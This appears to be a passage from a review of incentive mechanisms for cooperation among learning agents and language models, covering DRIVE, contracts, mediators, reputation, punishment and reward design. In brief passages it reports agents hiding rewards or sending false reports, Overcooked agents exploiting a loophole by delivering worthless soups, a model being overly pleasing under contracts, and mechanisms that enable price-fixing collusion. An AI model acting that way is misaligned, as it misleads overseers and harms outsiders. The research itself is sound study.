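A payment that is large enough now may be too small if the rewards change. MATE, an existing method, has agents exchange tokens of a fixed value. In case C, each token must be worth at least 6. If every payoff triples, each token must be worth at least 18, even though the agents face the same choice.

*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) instead bases the incentive on the difference between the agents' rewards. In its method, DRIVE, an agent that does at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts the reported reward from its own recent average and sends back the difference, which both agents use to adjust their rewards. Suppose one agent in case C chooses its private goal every round while its partner chooses the shared one. The first agent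 reports 12, and its partner, with an average of 0, replies with −12. The adjustment moves 12 from the first agent to its partner, so they swap payoffs.

| Case C under DRIVE | The other goes shared | The other goes private |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent goes shared** | 10 | 12 |
| **The agent goes private** | 0 | 6 |

Choosing the shared goal is now the dominant strategy. It remains dominant if someone doubles every payoff or adds 100 to each, because the difference changes along with the payoffs.

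Altmann and colleagues tested DRIVE in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a coin-collecting game for two or four agents, and an orchard game for twelve. With constant rewards, DRIVE and MATE did about equally well in the two larger games. The researchers then made the rewards grow, shrink or fluctuate during training. DRIVE's agents kept cooperating, apart from brief dips when the rewards neared zero. Cooperation under MATE usually declined, sometimes below that of learners that gave each other no rewards. The incentive functions of Yang and colleagues kept working in the four-agent coin game but not in the others.

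DRIVE relies on honest reports. An agent in case C that stayed private and did not report its 12 would keep it. Altmann and colleagues accept that such an agent may escape the penalty for a while, but argue that it also loses the benefits of the exchange. They describe false replies as a weakness of the method, since these can penalise agents that did nothing wrong.

The swap also assumes that the shared goal is better for both agents. In case D, the swap would make choosing the shared goal at least as good as keeping the private one, whatever the partner does. This would move the agents from a total of 24 towards a total of 20.

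### Contracts and mediators

Agents don't have to rely on each other's honesty if somebody else can enforce their agreements. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) let learning agents voluntarily accept contracts, which are binding transfers of reward that depend on the state of the environment. They proved that if the agents can observe everything and choose from a rich enough range of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium is best for the group. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if each agent's plan remains its best reply at every point in the game, including points that play never reaches, which rules out empty threats.

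In case C, a suitable contract lets each agent that goes shared collect 7 from the other.

| Case C under the contract | The other goes shared | The other goes private |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent goes shared** | 10 + 7 − 7 = 10 | 0 + 7 = 7 |
| **The agent goes private** | 12 − 7 = 5 | 6 |

An agent that chooses the shared goal alone now gets more than it would by staying with its private goal, so it doesn't need to trust its partner. If both agents choose the shared goal, the payments cancel out. Any payment above 6 has the same effect.

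The contract works because it binds both agents. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie that agents in a prisoner's dilemma won't cooperate if each can only commit itself to payments, without the other's agreement. The paper also notes that contracts which guarantee the largest total payoff may divide it very unequally.

A contract can require particular actions instead of payments, but such contracts can be harder to write. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) points out that an agent would have to specify which contracts it would accept for every joint action in every state. If writing a contract is costly, the agent would also bear that cost at each step where it entered one. Contracts over payments avoid this, but they require something agents can transfer without destroying its value. Tewolde and colleagues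 note that an object someone is attached to may be worth less to the person who receives it.

A mediator, a third party that chooses for any agent that delegates to it, makes the shared choice safe without payments. It announces its plan in advance. In case C, it could plan to send both agents to the shared site if both delegate, and to keep an agent at its private site if only that agent delegates. If both delegate, they earn 10 each. An agent that delegates alone earns what it would have earned by staying private, so it loses nothing by delegating. The same plan removes the doubt in case A, much as insurance does, but without needing an insurer ready to pay.

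### Repetition and reputation

Suppose the agents in case C meet repeatedly and both go shared until one of them stays private, after which both stay private for good. Game theorists call this strategy grim trigger. As before, δ is the discount factor, which can also stand for the probability of another round. An agent that keeps going shared expects 10/(1 − δ) in total, while one that stays private now expects 12 + 6δ/(1 − δ). Going shared is at least as good if

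δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (12 − 10)/(12 − 6) = 1/3.

Under grim trigger, an agent that defects gains 2 once and loses 4 in every later round. At δ = 1/3, the later rounds together count half as much as the current one, so the gain and the loss are equal. Win-stay, lose-shift needs δ above 1/2 in the same game because its punishment lasts only one round. Grim trigger supports cooperation among less patient agents, but a single mistake ends cooperation permanently.

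Patience makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Both agents always pursuing their private goals is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, because neither gains by switching to the shared goal alone.

When partners change every round, an agent's reputation can replace repeated meetings, but observers need to know its partners' earlier choices as well as the agent's own. Otherwise, an agent that stays private to punish a known defector looks like a defector itself. A rule called standing deals with this by giving an agent a bad label only if it defects against a partner in good standing.

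### Punishment that stops when it fails

Agents can also fine each other directly. Fining usually lowers the punisher's own reward too, so each agent would prefer to leave it to the others. In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) built agents that adjust their fines to the harm done and punish less often when punishment has no effect.

Each agent first trains a network to predict which of a partner's actions would reduce the agent's own reward the most. The agent treats those actions as defections, and the more strongly the network singles out an action, the larger the fine. The probability of punishing is 1 minus the fraction of earlier periods in which punishment failed to reduce the partner's defections.

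In one test, five agents could each contribute 1 to a pool, which was then tripled and shared equally. A contributor gets back 0.6 of its contribution and so loses 0.4. If each of the other four agents fines a non-contributor, contributing is worthwhile when each fine is above 0.1. The simulations needed slightly larger fines. A fine of 0.3 produced full cooperation at every cost to the punisher that the researchers tried, up to 1.4. A fine of 0.2 produced full cooperation only if punishing cost no more than 0.4.

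The agents also did well in four longer games, including a four-agent stag hunt, where their total reward was 19.0. That total fell to almost zero when Tang and colleagues replaced the trained network with a random one, so the method depends on punishing the right actions. Making the agents punish every defection left the total unchanged, because when all of them used the method, they soon stopped defecting and there was little to punish. Adjusting the probability of punishment did help against partners programmed to defect every time, because the agents wasted less reward on punishing them.

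The researchers built the punishment rule into all of these agents and made the fines large enough to offset the gains from defecting. The results show that punishment can work when agents reliably carry it out, but a self-interested agent might still leave punishing to others. The network also identifies whatever hurts the punisher, which isn't always what hurts the group.

### Four mechanisms in the same games

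Most experiments test one scheme in one or two games, which makes the schemes hard to compare. Tewolde and colleagues tested repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts with the same language models in the same four social dilemmas. In theory, all four schemes can sustain full cooperation in all four games.

Two of the games were a prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game. In the trust game, an investor decides whether to entrust more money to a partner, who decides whether to share the returns. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both earn that price. Otherwise, the seller with the lower price earns that price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. Each seller therefore wants to undercut the other slightly, which drives both prices down to 2.

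The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They told every agent to maximise its own points and gave the options neutral labels. In the repetition and reputation conditions, there was an 80 per cent chance of another round, and agents saw the last three rounds. In the mediator and contract conditions, each agent proposed a design, the agents voted, and they then decided whether to use the winning one. The researchers ran every combination of models three times, for a total of more than 50,000 decisions.

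The table puts the average payoffs on a scale where 0 per cent means that everyone defects and 100 per cent that everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
| Reputation, with the records of earlier partners | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
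| Mediator | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% |
| Contract | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

Repetition worked well in the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game but poorly in the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma. A lack of patience doesn't explain the difference, because the grim-trigger formula requires a continuation probability of between 0.25 and 0.625 in these games, and the actual probability was 0.8. Three of the models often defected in the first round of the two games where repetition worked poorly, before they had seen anyone else defect.

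Reputation did worse still, and cooperation fell further when models saw the fuller records that theory calls for. In the reputation conditions, models cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. In the prisoner's dilemma, when models saw only their partner's own record, lowering the chance of another round from 90 to 70 per cent raised the score from 32 to 54 per cent. Cooperation should be harder to sustain when fewer rounds are expected, so the models were evidently not following the logic that makes reputation work.

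Contracts did much better than the other mechanisms in the public goods game. Under 94 per cent of the proposed contracts, an agent did at least as well by contributing as by not contributing, whatever the others did. One such proposal was often enough for the whole group, because the agents could vote for it and then easily decide whether to contribute. Mediators did less well, mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to them even when it was in their interest.

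Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population of users who gradually switch to the models that earn more. Without a mechanism, this switching removed what little cooperation there was. With repetition, mediators or contracts, scores rose to between 99 and 100 per cent. In the simulation with hundreds of language-model strategies, similar imitation drove users away from the shared goal because selfish assistants earned more. Competition thus seems to favour whichever behaviour earns more, so it supports cooperation once a mechanism makes cooperation profitable.

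High average payoffs can hide losses for individual agents. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude earned 0.85 points on average, less than the 1 point everyone gets when nobody contributes, while Qwen earned 1.78, more than the 1.5 from full cooperation. Claude's results varied widely between repetitions, so the exact gap is uncertain, but Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too generous under contracts. An agent that understands a contract poorly, or is too willing to please, can therefore lose points to the others.

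The ranking changed when the researchers ran a stag hunt as a check. Two agents that both hunted the stag earned 5 points each.

| Mechanism | Average points in the stag hunt |
|---|---|
| None | 3.67 |
| Contract | 4.33 |
| Mediator | 4.71 |
| Repetition | 4.79 |
| Reputation, with the records of earlier partners | 4.89 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 4.96 |

Reputation was the weakest mechanism in the dilemmas, but here agents needed only some assurance about their partners, and nearly all of them reached the shared goal with it. Contracts helped least, since GPT-4o and Qwen did hardly better with them than with no mechanism, perhaps because the contracts complicated a simple game.

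None of the models is newer than 2025, and later ones may handle reputation or contracts better. Enforcement in the test was also free and perfect because the software carried out every contract and every mediator's plan. Outside a simulation, someone has to observe what the agents do, collect the payments and resist bribes. Repeated play needs no enforcer, so it may be the better choice where enforcement is expensive or nobody trusts the enforcer.

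### When a designer writes the rewards

A designer who trains all the agents can write incentives into their rewards without needing their consent. The designer can still get the incentives wrong, even if the bonus is the right size and rewards the right action.

*Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (Urgun and Gungor, 2026) shows this in Overcooked, a game in which two chefs cook and deliver soup. In Forced Coordination, one of the two kitchen layouts used, a counter separates the chefs, so one has to pass ingredients across it for the other to put in the pot. A soup with three onions earns a reward of 20, which the chefs split equally. Because learners rarely complete a soup by chance, the game also gives bonuses for steps along the way, such as 3 for putting an ingredient in the pot.

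The pair earned an average of 0.4 per episode when each bonus went only to the chef that performed the step, and 65.6 when the chefs split the same bonuses equally. The supplier benefited from finished soups in both conditions, but with unshared bonuses it got nothing for passing an onion until the pair delivered a soup, which almost never happened. Its position at first resembled case E.

The researchers confirmed the effect with a better reward program, which gave the cook 4.5 and the supplier 1.5 each time an ingredient went into the pot. When they gave all 6 to the cook, keeping the team's total bonus per ingredient the same, useful placements fell from 13.8 to 2.1 per episode and the return again dropped to 0.4. This effect depends on each agent learning from its own reward, because a single team reward is the same whichever agent receives the bonus.

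The original bonuses also had a loophole, because they paid 5 for picking up a cooked soup even if nobody had ordered it. Chefs trained on them delivered 407 soups in 150 test episodes, all of them worthless, and 386 of these contained a single onion.

Urgun and Gungor had a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, revise the program to repair the rewards, using measurements of which actions the rewards favoured. Its first attempt penalised worthless soups, and the chefs then earned nothing. Sharing the credit for useful placements and adding a small penalty for picking up a dish too early raised the return to 110.7 in a development run. Closing the rest of the loophole and crediting the supplier when the cook collected a valid soup raised it to 128.7.

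In the final tests on this layout, with five new training runs, the repaired rewards averaged 87.2, compared with 65.6 for the simple equal split, but the difference could be due to chance. The evidence for sharing the credit is much stronger, because the return fell in every run when the researchers stopped sharing it.

### Whose shared goal?

A designer also has to decide what the group should aim for. *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano, 2026) scores how well a group copes with disruptions, such as a sudden loss of apples from a shared orchard. The score combines how much the agents eat, how many apples remain, how unequal the shares are and how long agents go without food. The researchers ranked 500 episodes of random play by this score, inferred a reward that would favour the better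 ones, and added that reward to the one each agent received for its own harvest.

With this mixture, two agents ate the last apple in 13.2 per cent of episodes, far less often than agents trained with ordinary rewards. In a larger orchard, four agents trained with the mixture did so in 6 of 50 episodes, compared with 25 of 50 for agents rewarded only for their own harvest, and they ate more apples than those agents. Keeping part of the private goal served the group better than some rewards based on the group's score alone, which made the agents so cautious that they preserved the apples but ate few of them.

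Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues acknowledge that the incentives depend on which measures go into the score. A designer who left out inequality, for example, might reward a group in which one agent eats nearly everything, and the agents would be just as well aligned with that different goal.

The score may also leave out people who are not in the group. In the traveller's dilemma, the two sellers cooperate by keeping their price at 5, when competition would bring it down to 2. Contracts raised the sellers' score from 6 to 71 per cent, but buyers would call that price fixing. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their mechanisms could support such collusion. If a meeting at the shared site in case C harmed outsiders by 10, the contract would still bring both agents there. The agents would gain 8 between them, but the combined total for agents and outsiders would fall by 2.
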